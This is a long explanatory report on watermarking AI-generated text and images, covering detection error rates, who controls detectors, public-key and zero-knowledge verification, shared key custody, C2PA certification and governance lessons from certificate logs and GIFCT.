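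A company in this position may prefer a weak watermark, which could satisfy the law while exposing few of its customers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had chosen one. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two small models. They detected only 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, with false positives held to 1%. Detection in code was barely better than chance. Google and Anthropic may use stronger settings, but neither discloses its settings.

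A watermark can also be weak for an honest reason. On one of the two models, watermarked code passed its tests 3.1 percentage points less often than unmarked code. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required. That protects customers, but Nemecek and colleagues note that no provider reports how much of its output goes unmarked for this reason.

### The power to say who wrote a text

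Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, argues that a secret key gives a private company too much power over questions of authorship. The company can say whether its model wrote a text without giving any evidence that others can check, so it could falsely claim that its model wrote a text or falsely deny it.

Räz imagines an official who wants strict regulation of AI and who wrote a dissertation without AI. Somebody submits part of the dissertation to an AI company's detector, and the company falsely reports finding its watermark. The official may have to resign, and the company avoids the regulation. Räz admits that the story is a bit contrived, but points out that plagiarism charges have damaged real politicians, including the former German defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg.

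Other evidence limits this power. A library copy of the dissertation from before the model existed would disprove the accusation. A company caught lying would also discredit its detector, so false accusations seem not worth the risk for a large company. They would be more tempting if the target were important and the text recent.

False negatives are easier to hide and could be profitable. Räz suggests that once watermarks become normal, companies could sell "ghostwriting access", meaning unmarked output at a premium. A company might even mark this output with a second secret key that its public detector doesn't check, so that it could still keep its own text out of its training data. European law now prohibits selling unmarked output in most cases. Where no law requires a mark, companies can sell unmarked output openly. Businesses that use OpenAI's API, for example, get unmarked text unless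 they ask for the watermark.

Räz would give the watermark keys to an independent clearing house, which would run the detectors for all companies. An AI company then couldn't fake a positive result for the official's dissertation, because it can't change the words of an existing text and wouldn't control the test. It could still sell unmarked text, which the clearing house couldn't detect. The clearing house could also report false results itself.

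### Judging competitors' output

A company that runs the main detector can affect its competitors as well as its own customers. Google decides which companies' marks its portal covers, how it words the results and who may run checks in bulk. If platforms adopted the portal as the standard test, a company with a different watermark might have to switch to SynthID for its pictures to be recognised.

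Detection also has commercial value. AI developers want to keep AI-generated material out of their training data because it can make new models worse. Räz notes that a company's secret key would identify only its own text, so companies would contaminate one another's training data unless they cooperated. An operator that could test for several companies' marks would have an advantage, especially if it limited other companies' bulk checks. There appears to be no public evidence that Google has used its detector in this way. For OpenAI's images and audio, other companies can use OpenAI's separate detection tool instead.

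Companies also judge each other's methods. OpenAI published no figures for its comparison of textGrain with SynthID for text, so a customer choosing between them has to rely on OpenAI's judgement of a competitor's method.

### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about who uses a text detector. OpenAI's concern about wrong results is reasonable, because a public website would show those results to people with no training in statistics. Wider access also helps attackers, a problem Susser and colleagues discuss as the "detection dilemma".

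OpenAI's handling of images and audio supports this explanation. Their watermarks are much more robust than those in text, and anyone can use the company's checker for them, so OpenAI isn't hiding all its output from scrutiny. But a commercial motive could also explain the difference. Many students and office workers are ChatGPT customers, and they have more to fear from a text detector than from an image detector.

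A company can act on these reasons without making every decision itself. OpenAI currently decides which researchers may examine its text detector, so critics have to ask OpenAI for permission. An outside body could approve applicants instead, under the same security rules.

### Measuring whole collections instead of single items

Many of these problems come from using watermarks to judge one item at a time. Susser and colleagues propose using them mainly to measure how much of a collection, such as a university's essays or a music service's songs, is AI-generated. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater to track a disease without testing each resident.

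The example of 10,000 passages shows the advantage. With 1% of passages marked, the detector flagged 179, and most of those flags were wrong. But a university that knows the detector's error rates can correct the total. If r is the share flagged, the estimated share of marked passages is

p = (r − f) / (d − f) = (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%

The university gets the right answer without knowing which flags were correct. With 10,000 passages, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

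This method still depends on honest calibration. If the false positive rate were actually 2% but the university believed it was 1%, the detector would flag about 278 passages and the estimate would rise to 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. A larger collection reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a wrong error rate. Dao and colleagues' results are therefore a problem for this method too, particularly for comparisons between years.

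Susser and colleagues expect less resistance to this kind of measurement. A student who faces no punishment has little reason to remove a watermark, and removing enough marks to change a total would take far more effort than removing one from a single essay. AI companies might also object less to publishing totals than to labelling each item. But a university that can test 10,000 essays can also look up one student's result, so it would be wise for somebody else to test copies without names.

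Institutions would also respond differently to results. A university that found AI text in a third of its essays might redesign its assignments instead of prosecuting students. Susser and colleagues cite arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review. It stopped accepting some kinds of computer science papers, including surveys, after a surge in AI-written submissions. It had to estimate the growth in these submissions roughly, but watermarks could have measured it.

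This approach would not help a reader check a single suspicious paragraph, so fewer people would need access to a detector. Those who did, such as universities, platforms and outside researchers, would need to run thousands of tests, know the detector's error rates and have a representative sample of the collection. The platform controls that sample, so it would gain some of the power that the AI company now has. A music service that saves on royalties by promoting AI-generated songs might not want anyone to count them, and a regulator might have to order it to provide the data.

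The totals would cover only companies whose detectors the researchers could use, and would miss content from models that people run without a watermark. Susser and colleagues consider this acceptable because a few large providers produce much of the content. But an accused student couldn't use a total to prove their innocence, and the journalist with the flood picture would still need a detector that could test a single file.

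## Can outsiders check a watermark without being able to remove or forge it?

Outsiders can check some watermarks without being able to forge them, but researchers have found no way to stop people from removing them. If newspapers and universities could run reliable checks themselves, they wouldn't have to trust AI companies to judge the companies' own output. Researchers have proposed watermarks with separate keys for marking and checking, proofs that a company ran its detector correctly, and keys that several organisations hold jointly. No large AI company appears to use any of these for its watermarks.

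### Why the same secret marks and detects

With the green-list method, a detector uses the key to work out the favoured words, as the model did when it wrote the text. Anyone with the key can therefore forge the watermark by choosing favoured words, or remove it by avoiding them. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) calls this secret-key watermarking because the same key embeds and detects the mark.

Publishing the key would let outsiders run the test themselves. As Fairoze, Garg and colleagues point out in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), a patient could then check whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record without showing the summary to the company, and a court could test a harmful text without relying on the accused company.

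A published key would let anyone add the watermark to human writing, so the company could no longer use it to show which texts were its own.

### How much does a public detector give away?

A company can let the public use a detector without publishing the key, as Google does for images. Companies restrict access to text detectors, partly because attackers could use the detector's answers to guide their edits. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this would help attackers. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Maryland, generated 1,000 marked answers averaging about 360 tokens and had a second model reword them to try to remove the marks. They also tried to add marks to human answers by rewording them. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. TextSeal is Meta's text watermark.

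| What the attacker can see | Green-list mark removed | Green-list mark forged | TextSeal mark removed | TextSeal mark forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 90.1% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.1% |
| A yes or no answer | 96.1% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| A score for every word | 100% | 78.6% | 99.5% | 6.2% |

Rewording already removed most marks without a detector, so a detector's yes or no answer raised the removal rate by only 6 to 11 percentage points. It hardly helped with forgery. Detailed scores were much more dangerous. Attackers who used them to replace individual words, instead of rewording the whole text, forged TextSeal's mark in 48% of cases. An exact score for the whole passage is almost as useful to an attacker, who can estimate the detailed scores from it.

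These results support letting outsiders use text detectors that answer only yes or no, with a limit on queries. They also suggest that a company should disclose exact scores only in a dispute, for example to an accused student. Outsiders would still depend on the company's server, because if they could download the detector, they could read the scores inside it. OpenAI's other reason for restricting access, that people may misread the results, would also still apply.

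### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that would let people run a detector on their own computers. TextSeal has two keys and picks one at random for each word. Meta could publish one key and keep the other secret. Other companies could then build the public key into their own tools. If somebody used the public key to remove or forge the watermark, they would change the part made with that key more than the part made with the secret key, and Meta could detect the imbalance.

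This method weakens the signal. The researchers also adapted the method to green lists, so the earlier example can illustrate the effect. In that 200-word passage, 65% of the words were favoured, giving a z-score of 4.2. If only half the words followed the public key, about 57.5% would be favoured under that key, and a passage would need 800 words to reach the same z-score. Even the company, using both keys, would need about 400 words.

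The private test also misses some tampering, because a careful attacker can stop before the two halves differ too much. Such attackers fooled the public detector almost every time by replacing words, and up to 45% of their forgeries passed the private tests too. A newspaper with a positive result from the public half would therefore still have to ask the company whether the mark was genuine. The public result alone may be good enough for a platform deciding which posts to examine, but a university shouldn't use it to accuse a student.

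### Text watermarks with a public key

Fairoze and colleagues separate the two abilities completely. A private key creates the mark and a public key checks it, as with Content Credentials. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes theirs as the first proposal of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a short opening passage as usual.
2. The company's software calculates a hash of that passage and signs it with the private key. The signature takes up 328 bits, or 360 with extra bits for correcting errors.
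3. The software hides the signature in the text that follows. For each block of 16 or 32 characters, the model tries different continuations until the hash of one gives the next one or two bits of the signature.
4. A checker recalculates the hashes, reads out the signature and uses the public key to test whether it belongs to the opening passage.

Unmarked text has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the company doesn't have to set a threshold, and an accused student wouldn't have to wonder whether the company's key was one of the bad ones. A forger without the private key can't sign a new passage, but can copy a marked one word for word. Checking took about 0.01 seconds in the researchers' tests.

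However, the signature needed about 1,000 tokens in the more compact versions and 2,000 in another, far more than most emails or social media posts contain. It is also fragile, because each hash depends on the text before it, so one changed word will usually spoil the bits that follow. If an editor changes one token in 100 at random, the chance that a 1,000-token signature survives untouched is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The researchers accept that the mark is easy to remove.

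Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent removal either. *Watermarks in the Sand* presents a proof that, in general, no watermark can withstand every attacker who can alter the content without making it worse.

*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public-key watermark designed to survive ordinary editing. The company signs a short identifier and lists it in a public registry. Each word the model writes counts as a vote on one of 96 yes-or-no questions about the identifier. A checker takes the majority answer to each question and compares the answers with the registered identifiers, so the check can tolerate a few wrong votes.

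The researchers tested this on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens. After each of eight changes, such as replacing 10% of the tokens or cutting a quarter of the text, the detector found the watermark in at least 29 of the 30. With 500-token texts, the worst result was 24 of 30. The detector didn't identify any of the 90 control texts as watermarked. The model needed about three attempts per token to generate a 2,000-token text. The changes didn't include paraphrasing, which does the most damage to other text watermarks.

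The default threshold also required only half of the answers to match, roughly what chance would produce. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the detector still recognised 94% of the marked texts on average. A more serious problem is that the prototype has only a placeholder for the component that would let outsiders read the votes without being able to produce them. If anyone could work out the votes, a forger could write new text to match an identifier already in the registry. The test therefore shows that the voting method can survive edits, but not that it can prevent forgery.

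The checker must also know the context in which the model wrote the text, including the user's prompt. A reader who finds a paragraph online won't normally have the prompt, and the user may not want to publish it.

Other designs have similar gaps. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it, so a company can publish the detector and keep the other network secret. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the secret network from the detector. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) develops a theory of watermarks that resist forgery and survive limited edits, with secret-key and public-key versions. According to Milis and colleagues, no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

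### The same problem in images

An ordinary digital signature covers the exact contents of a file, so compressing a picture invalidates its signature. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at Google DeepMind, describes an attempt to solve this problem. A neural network produces a short numerical summary of what the picture shows. The company signs the summary, then hides both the summary and the signature in the picture with a durable watermark. A checker extracts both, verifies the signature with the public key and compares the signed summary with a new summary of the picture.

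This would work if two different pictures never had the same summary. But the researchers found that attackers can make today's networks give matching summaries to pictures that look different. A forger could then attach a valid signature to a false picture. They conclude that nobody can build the system securely without a major advance in deep learning. However, they found a weak tendency for better networks to be harder to fool, so the problem may become easier with time.

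Space is another difficulty. A signature as long as the one in the text scheme wouldn't fit into SynthID's 136 bits or Video Seal's 256, and an image watermark would have to hold the summary as well.

### Proving that the detector ran correctly

A company can instead keep its key secret and prove that it used the detector honestly with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that shows a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Duan and colleagues developed such proofs for several text watermarks, including green lists and SynthID-Text.

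The company first publishes a hash of its key, called a commitment. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but it prevents the company from switching keys later, because finding another key with the same hash is practically impossible. When somebody disputes a result, the company runs the detector and produces a proof that it tested the exact passage with the committed key and counted the favoured words correctly. Anyone can check the proof in less than two seconds.

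Producing the proof takes longer. With the most efficient settings, it took around 16 seconds for green lists and 32 seconds for SynthID-Text, including setup, on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. At 32 seconds per proof, a service with a million requests a day would need about 370 such servers running constantly. It would need far fewer if it produced proofs only for disputed results.

The researchers also had to replace the random number generators in both watermarks with ones better suited to proofs. So Google and Anthropic would probably have to change how their models mark text, and the reported times don't apply to text already in circulation.

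A proof would protect the falsely accused official in Räz's story. The company couldn't prove a match that its committed key didn't produce, or deny a real match by secretly testing with a different key. But a proof doesn't show that the threshold is fair, that the key has a low false positive rate, or that the company marks all its output with the committed key. The person asking for the test also has to send the company the passage, and the company can refuse to run it.

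These proofs reveal the exact number of favoured words, the kind of detail that helped attackers in the experiment by Milis and colleagues. A safer version would reveal only whether the number was above or below the threshold.

*PP-Mark* applies zero-knowledge proofs to the marking of an image instead of the running of a detector. The company issues a receipt with each image, showing that it followed the marking procedure with its secret key. Anyone can then check the image without using the company's server. A quick check of the watermark alone takes 0.72 seconds. In a test where attackers had full access to the detector, this check accepted 76% of their forgeries, while a check that also required a valid receipt accepted none.

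The researchers estimate that each receipt would take 17 seconds to produce, and each takes up 2.81 megabytes. Google marks roughly 100 million images and videos a day, so it would need about 20,000 machines working constantly to issue a receipt for each one, and the receipts would total 281 terabytes a day. A company might therefore issue receipts only for pictures that need strong evidence, such as those it supplies to news agencies.

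A receipt is also valid only for the exact pixels. If a social network compresses the picture, only the quick check still works, and it needs data specific to that picture, which the method stores in the picture's metadata. A screenshot wouldn't include that data. According to the paper, an ordinary signature is simpler and sufficient if people trust the signer and only need to know that the pixels are unchanged.

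### Dividing a key among custodians

Several organisations can also share control of an ordinary secret key. For example, a university, a press association, a regulator, a court and a security company could each hold one share, and any three of them could run the detector together.

The standard way to create the shares uses a parabola. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives a different point on the curve. Three points are enough to draw the parabola and find the key. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two custodians who combine their points learn nothing about the key.

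Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, and that the five chances are independent. A thief needs at least three shares. The chance of getting them is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five custodians are compromised. With a single custodian, the risk would be 5%.

The same sum gives the risk that nobody can run the detector. If each custodian is offline 5% of the time, the service fails only when at least three are offline at once, which is again 0.12% of the time. Requiring more custodians to take part makes theft harder but failures more common:

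| Who must take part | Key exposed | Detector unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

However, the custodians may not be independent. They could all use the same software or cloud provider, or be subject to the same government. If there is a 1% chance each year that one flaw exposes all five shares, the total risk when three of the five are needed rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Choosing organisations in different countries with different software would help more than adding a sixth custodian with the same weakness.

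A thief could also collect shares over several years. If the shares never change, the chance that at least three custodians are compromised within five years is about 8%. The custodians can reduce this risk by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same key, which makes the old shares useless. Replacing them every year would lower the five-year risk to about 0.6%.

These figures leave out the AI company's own copy of the key. If that copy also has a 5% risk, the total risk is about 5.1% with the key split, compared with 9.8% if one outside custodian held a second complete copy. Splitting the key makes it safer to let outsiders run the detector, but as with a single custodian, the full benefit comes only when the company no longer needs its copy.

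The custodians must also avoid putting the key together on one computer, because a thief could then steal it. Instead, each custodian can do part of the calculation, and they can combine the results without anyone seeing the whole key. This is slower than running an ordinary detector, and much slower for images, where the detector is a large neural network. It also doesn't stop three dishonest custodians from working together to forge a mark.

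A company could also give different outsiders keys with different limits. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a watermark that associates each output with certain attributes. Each detection key works only on outputs whose attributes fit a set policy, and all other outputs look unmarked to the person holding it. For example, a university might receive a key that works only on text from one academic year. Anyone who stole that key would learn nothing about text from other years. This differs from splitting the key, which limits what any one custodian can do alone.

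### What a blockchain can prove

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules, so no single participant can easily change an old entry. AI companies could use one to register their keys or the content they generate.

The ledger could prove that an entry existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. This would be useful for the commitments that zero-knowledge proofs rely on. If Anthropic had recorded a commitment to its key in August 2026, it couldn't later pretend to have used a different key. It also couldn't show one commitment to a regulator and another to a newspaper, because both would see the same ledger. A company could record revoked keys and changes to its detector in the same way.

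But the ledger can't show that an entry was true when somebody made it. A person who registers a photograph first may have stolen it, and a company could register a real photograph as AI-generated. The registry in *DHMark* has a similar limit, even though the company signs every record. A match shows that the text contains a mark the company authorised, but not that its model wrote the whole document, because somebody could have pasted a marked passage into their own article. A missing entry proves very little, as with a missing watermark.

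Matching a file to its entry is also difficult. An ordinary hash changes completely when a platform compresses a picture, so the registry would need the same kind of fingerprints as an image database, with the same risk of false matches. Fairoze and colleagues point out that a database of all AI-generated images also has problems if companies don't share their storage. A blockchain could give them shared storage, but at 32 bytes per entry, hashes of Google's images and videos alone would add about 3.2 gigabytes a day to every full copy, or more than a terabyte a year.

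Google could greatly reduce this by combining each day's hashes into one and recording only that hash. Proving that a picture was in the day's collection would then require about 27 other hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. But this proof would have to be attached to the picture as metadata, which platforms often remove, or kept in a database that Google controls.

Permanent entries can harm users too. If an entry links a picture to an account, neither the user nor the company can delete that entry later. Companies can avoid this by registering only keys, commitments and software versions, which are also what a shared ledger is most useful for.

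A blockchain isn't essential for those. Several organisations could keep copies of an ordinary public log and compare them. The web already has such logs for website certificates, and Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them since 2018. This makes false certificates like DigiNotar's easier to discover. With either a blockchain or an ordinary log, somebody still has to confirm that a key listed under Anthropic's name belongs to Anthropic.

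## Which arrangements divide control?

An AI company can keep its own watermark key while other organisations set the rules, test its detector and withdraw approval if the detector fails. C2PA works roughly this way for Content Credentials, and Nemecek and colleagues propose a stricter version for watermarks. There are lessons for both in two older shared systems, the public logs of website certificates and a database of terrorist content run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Srinivasan's registry and a key split among custodians also divide control, and companies could add either to these arrangements.

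| | Content Credentials | Three-layer proposal | Certificate logs | GIFCT database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules | C2PA's Steering Committee | Regulators, using a consortium's tests | Browser makers | GIFCT and its members |
| Holds the keys | Each signer | Each AI company | Each certificate authority and log operator | Nobody; members share fingerprints |
| Runs the checks | Anyone with a checking tool | Each AI company | Browsers | Each platform |
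| Audits | C2PA, mostly from applicants' own evidence | Accredited laboratories | Anyone who reads the logs | Members can question entries, but the public can't see them |
| Can be removed | Products and certificate authorities, by C2PA | Certified systems, by the certifier | Authorities and logs, by browser makers | Members, by GIFCT |

### The C2PA trust list

Anyone, including a forger, can attach a signed note to a picture, so a checking tool needs a way to identify trusted signers. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, the companies that issue signing certificates. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, certified checking tools must consult this list, and certified products must sign with a certificate that traces back to an authority on it.

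C2PA's Steering Committee governs the list and the conformance programme, which certifies products. A task force handles the daily work, according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, who helped design the programme. Under C2PA's charter, each steering member appoints one representative. If the representatives can't agree, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the members who attend regularly. If there were 12 such members, any four could block a decision.

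The committee began with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists Sony as co-chair. OpenAI sits on the committee and also has a certified product. One company would struggle to capture a committee that includes its competitors, but the members share an interest in rules their own products can easily meet.

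Suppose a start-up makes a photo editor and wants checking tools to trust its signatures. It doesn't have to join C2PA. Perry and Scouten (2025), in *C2PA & CAWG*, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describe the process:

1. The start-up sends an expression of interest and signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It documents the editor's security, including how the editor creates and stores keys.
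3. The programme's staff assess the application and, if they accept it, add the editor to a public list of conforming products.
4. The start-up gets a signing certificate from a listed authority. The certificate records an assurance level, which indicates how well the product guards against misuse.

According to C2PA's *FAQs*, certificate authorities set the price of certificates. SSL.com now offers some applicants free certificates at the lowest level. Its chief executive, Leo Grove, writes in *The Trust Briefing August 2026* (2026) that entry costs have stalled other security standards by shutting out all but the biggest companies. The authorities also have to compete, because C2PA (2025) will list any organisation that meets its published certificate policy.

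C2PA can remove a product or a certificate authority from its lists, and a certificate authority can revoke a single certificate. The legal agreements provide for mediation and dispute resolution. However, under the charter, appeals against the Steering Committee's decisions go back to its chair and the committee, so a start-up whose competitors sit on the committee may not trust the process. Removal and revocation also have little effect if checking tools ignore them, as many did with Nikon's revoked certificates.

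IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers that is separate from C2PA's list. IPTC, rather than C2PA, could therefore confirm a newspaper's identity, provided that readers' tools check both lists. IPTC accepts a certificate only if it is used to sign for one organisation, since a certificate shared by several publishers would make all of them appear verified.

### What critics say about C2PA's certification

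C2PA says its certification programme gives the public confidence in products and guarantees that they work together. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines a product's code or tests how it behaves. They changed the GPS location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The location could be the most important fact in a dispute about a protest, but the standard had allowed the phone to leave it outside the signed data.

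C2PA knew about the lack of outside checks when it launched the programme. Perry said in May 2025 that it had no mechanism yet for confirming companies' claims, and by November he and Scouten had tentatively scheduled independent assessments for the second quarter of 2026. Young and colleagues note that the programme now enforces security levels, so a checking tool can treat a well-protected camera differently from a poorly protected one. But if a company describes its security inaccurately, its certificate may show the wrong level.

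Other criticism concerns people outside the programme. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that content can seem less trustworthy simply because it lacks credentials. In its own harms assessment, C2PA (2024) acknowledged that it might be hard to get specialist tools onto the trust list and that audiences might come to distrust small publishers without credentials. It also warned that people would be unable to contest a misleading result, and rated this harm "high" on all five of its measures. A certified company can use the dispute procedure in its agreement with C2PA, but a photographer whose picture fails a check has no such agreement.

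### Three layers for watermarks

Nemecek and colleagues would require the outside testing that C2PA postponed. Their proposal combines technical requirements, independent audits and legal enforcement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would certify watermarking systems and keep a public registry of results. A consortium would maintain the tests, because NIST updates its standards too slowly to keep up with AI.

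The tests would come from existing research benchmarks for text, images and audio. A company could submit its whole watermarking system, or keep the system private and let the testers query its detector. To pass, the detector would have to find at least 90% of marked items after ordinary edits and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones. For the most critical uses, it would have to find at least 95% and wrongly flag no more than 0.1%.

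By this standard, the image and video watermarks in the researchers' tests would pass, AudioSeal would fail on sped-up clips, and SynthID-Text would fail even before editing. After a model summarised the texts, the detector found SynthID-Text in 32.9% of marked texts but also wrongly flagged 27.5% of unmarked ones, so a positive result was very weak evidence that a text had been marked.

A pass mark has to specify both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. At AudioSeal's published threshold, the detector found the watermark in only one of five noisy clips. When the researchers reset the threshold to allow 1% false positives, it found the watermark in 93.4% of a larger set of 500. If the rules specified only the detection rate, a company could pass by lowering its threshold until the detector flagged almost everything.

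The proposal would require certification for sensitive uses such as education and elections. This could keep AI writing tools out of schools, because no major text watermark has been shown to remain detectable after paraphrasing at anything near a 90% rate. Nemecek and colleagues prefer the same pass mark for every medium so that people can compare results. Regulators could instead set a lower pass mark for text, but schools would then need a clear warning that a certified detector misses a lot of edited work.

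Accredited laboratories would test each system before release, at regular intervals afterwards, and after any serious failure. The public would get a detector with a limit on queries. Auditors could make more queries but would have to work on the company's premises, so that the detector never left the company's control. If a detector flagged none of about 3,000 unmarked items, that would be good evidence that its false positive rate was below 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

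A company could still submit a strong watermark for testing and use a weaker one in its products. Nemecek and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years until independent researchers measured their emissions on the road. To prevent this, each company would publish a hash of its certified settings, and auditors would check that the system in use matched it. For a basic certificate, the watermark could identify a company or model but not a user.

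NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, so the United States would enforce the rules through government purchasing, as it already does for encryption products. Elsewhere, regulators could fine companies or bar them from sensitive uses. Countries would recognise one another's certificates, as many already do for secure computer products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The researchers expect the first shared tests to take about a year, and enforcement and mutual recognition to take two to four years.

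If countries recognised each other's certificates, a company would not have to repeat the same tests in each one. But Nemecek and colleagues include China's internet regulator among the certifiers, and other governments may doubt its independence, just as China may doubt NIST's. Governments could accept foreign certificates while keeping the right to rerun the tests.

### Would this shut out small developers?

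Nemecek and colleagues accept that new tests and institutions would slow AI development, particularly for small firms and open-source projects. They propose public funding for the test library, so that developers would pay little beyond the cost of uploading a system. Only sensitive uses would require the full audit, and the organisation using the model for that purpose would pay for it. A volunteer who released an open model would not have to pay for an audit if a company later sold the model to schools. Small companies could also pay reduced fees.

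This protects the volunteer better than it protects the volunteer's model. A school supplier choosing between an open model that needs an expensive audit and a large company's model that is already certified will probably choose the certified one. Several suppliers could share the cost of the audit, but they would all have to use the same certified settings.

Another objection is that a watermark robust enough to pass the tests would also be useful for surveillance. The researchers reply that basic certification prevents this by banning user-level keys, and they would also limit how long companies could keep records of detector queries. However, a government that enforces these safeguards could change the conditions to trace users, although auditors in other countries might then refuse to recognise its certificates.

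Some people prefer voluntary schemes because companies can adapt them quickly as techniques improve. Nemecek and colleagues argue that without outside tests, companies will tend to do the minimum that looks like compliance. OpenAI withheld its earlier text watermark partly for fear of losing users, which suggests that this concern is justified.

### What certificate logs can teach

When a certificate authority submits a new certificate to the public logs, each log returns a signed promise to publish it. Chrome checks for these promises, so an intruder who steals an authority's key can't get Chrome to accept a false certificate without revealing it in the logs.

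In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google, an outsider, soon found others in the logs, which showed that Symantec's account was incomplete. Symantec's wider investigation added more than 2,600 to the count. In 2018 Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system.

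Logs help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to the infrastructure company Cloudflare, without its permission. Cloudflare noticed only after others reported them, and admitted that its monitoring had failed.

A watermark log couldn't expose forgeries so directly, because a forger doesn't have to register a picture before posting it, but it could expose changes made by companies and certifiers. Suppose a detector began to flag genuine photographs on 4 March. If a public log showed that the company had changed its threshold on 3 March, newspapers would know which results to question. They would be more likely to notice the change if the company also had to tell everyone who had used the detector that week.

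### What the terrorist-content database can teach

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. When a member company finds a terrorist video, it can add a digital fingerprint of the video to a shared database. Other members compare new uploads with the fingerprints and can remove a match without reviewing it again. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019, Facebook shared fingerprints of more than 800 versions of the attacker's video, which helped other platforms find copies.

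The same mechanism can spread a mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised the database in 2020 because one company's judgement could lead to removals across many platforms, and outsiders couldn't inspect the entries. GIFCT leaves each member to decide what to do about a match, but a small platform with few moderators may simply delete it. A fingerprint also can't show whether the person posting a video is promoting an attack or documenting a war crime.

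If ten platforms each had a 5% chance of wrongly deleting a video and decided independently, the chance that all ten would delete it would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they all copied one platform's decision, the chance would be 5%.

Corrections may not spread as easily as removals. In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board reported that Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its internal database for matching images. Of the 215 people who appealed after Meta removed their posts, 98% succeeded, yet Meta left the cartoon in the database until the case reached the Board.

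If one platform labelled a photograph as AI-generated and nine others copied the label, a successful appeal to the first would leave nine false labels in place. Platforms should therefore share the watermark detector's name, version and result, and each decide how to act on the result. They should also have to pass on corrections to everyone who received the original result.

### A disputed photograph of police violence

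A bystander photographs a police officer hitting a protester with a baton. Before posting the picture, she uses an AI tool to replace the faces of two other protesters so that the police can't identify them. The tool adds a watermark. The police detect the watermark and announce that the violence is fake.

The detector has correctly found that an AI tool processed the picture, but the police have drawn the wrong conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* warned during the 2024 election year that propagandists could cause the same confusion deliberately by using AI to slightly edit a picture of a real event. A newspaper that sees only the positive result can't tell whether it comes from a small edit, a forged watermark, a false alarm or a fabricated scene. The photographer still has the original, but she doesn't want the police to learn her name.

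**With a sole operator**, the newspaper gets an answer from one website in about a minute. The operator holds every key, so it can identify the company behind the watermark and check whether that company's key is known to have been stolen. If the photographer sends the original through the newspaper, the operator can test that too and find no mark. But the photographer is appealing to the organisation whose result she disputes, and nobody else can repeat the test. If a key has been stolen, the operator may be slow to admit it, as DigiNotar was. Even without demanding a false result, a government could ask the operator to delay the appeal until the public had lost interest.

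**With separate company detectors**, the newspaper may have to try several before one finds the watermark. The company whose detector finds it may have a record of the edit, which could show that its tool changed only two faces and largely settle the argument about the watermark. But the company might refuse to investigate, and its records could lead the police to the photographer's account. A company based abroad may be better able to resist a police request, but she probably didn't choose her editing tool for that reason.

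**With a shared standard and independent audit**, the company keeps its key and detector, but an accredited laboratory can repeat the test. The newspaper receives the result in a common format, with the detector's version and certified error rate. To investigate a possible false alarm, the laboratory could test 1,000 unedited photographs from the same model of phone. At a certified error rate of 0.1%, the detector should flag about one. If it flagged 30, the original result would be much weaker evidence.

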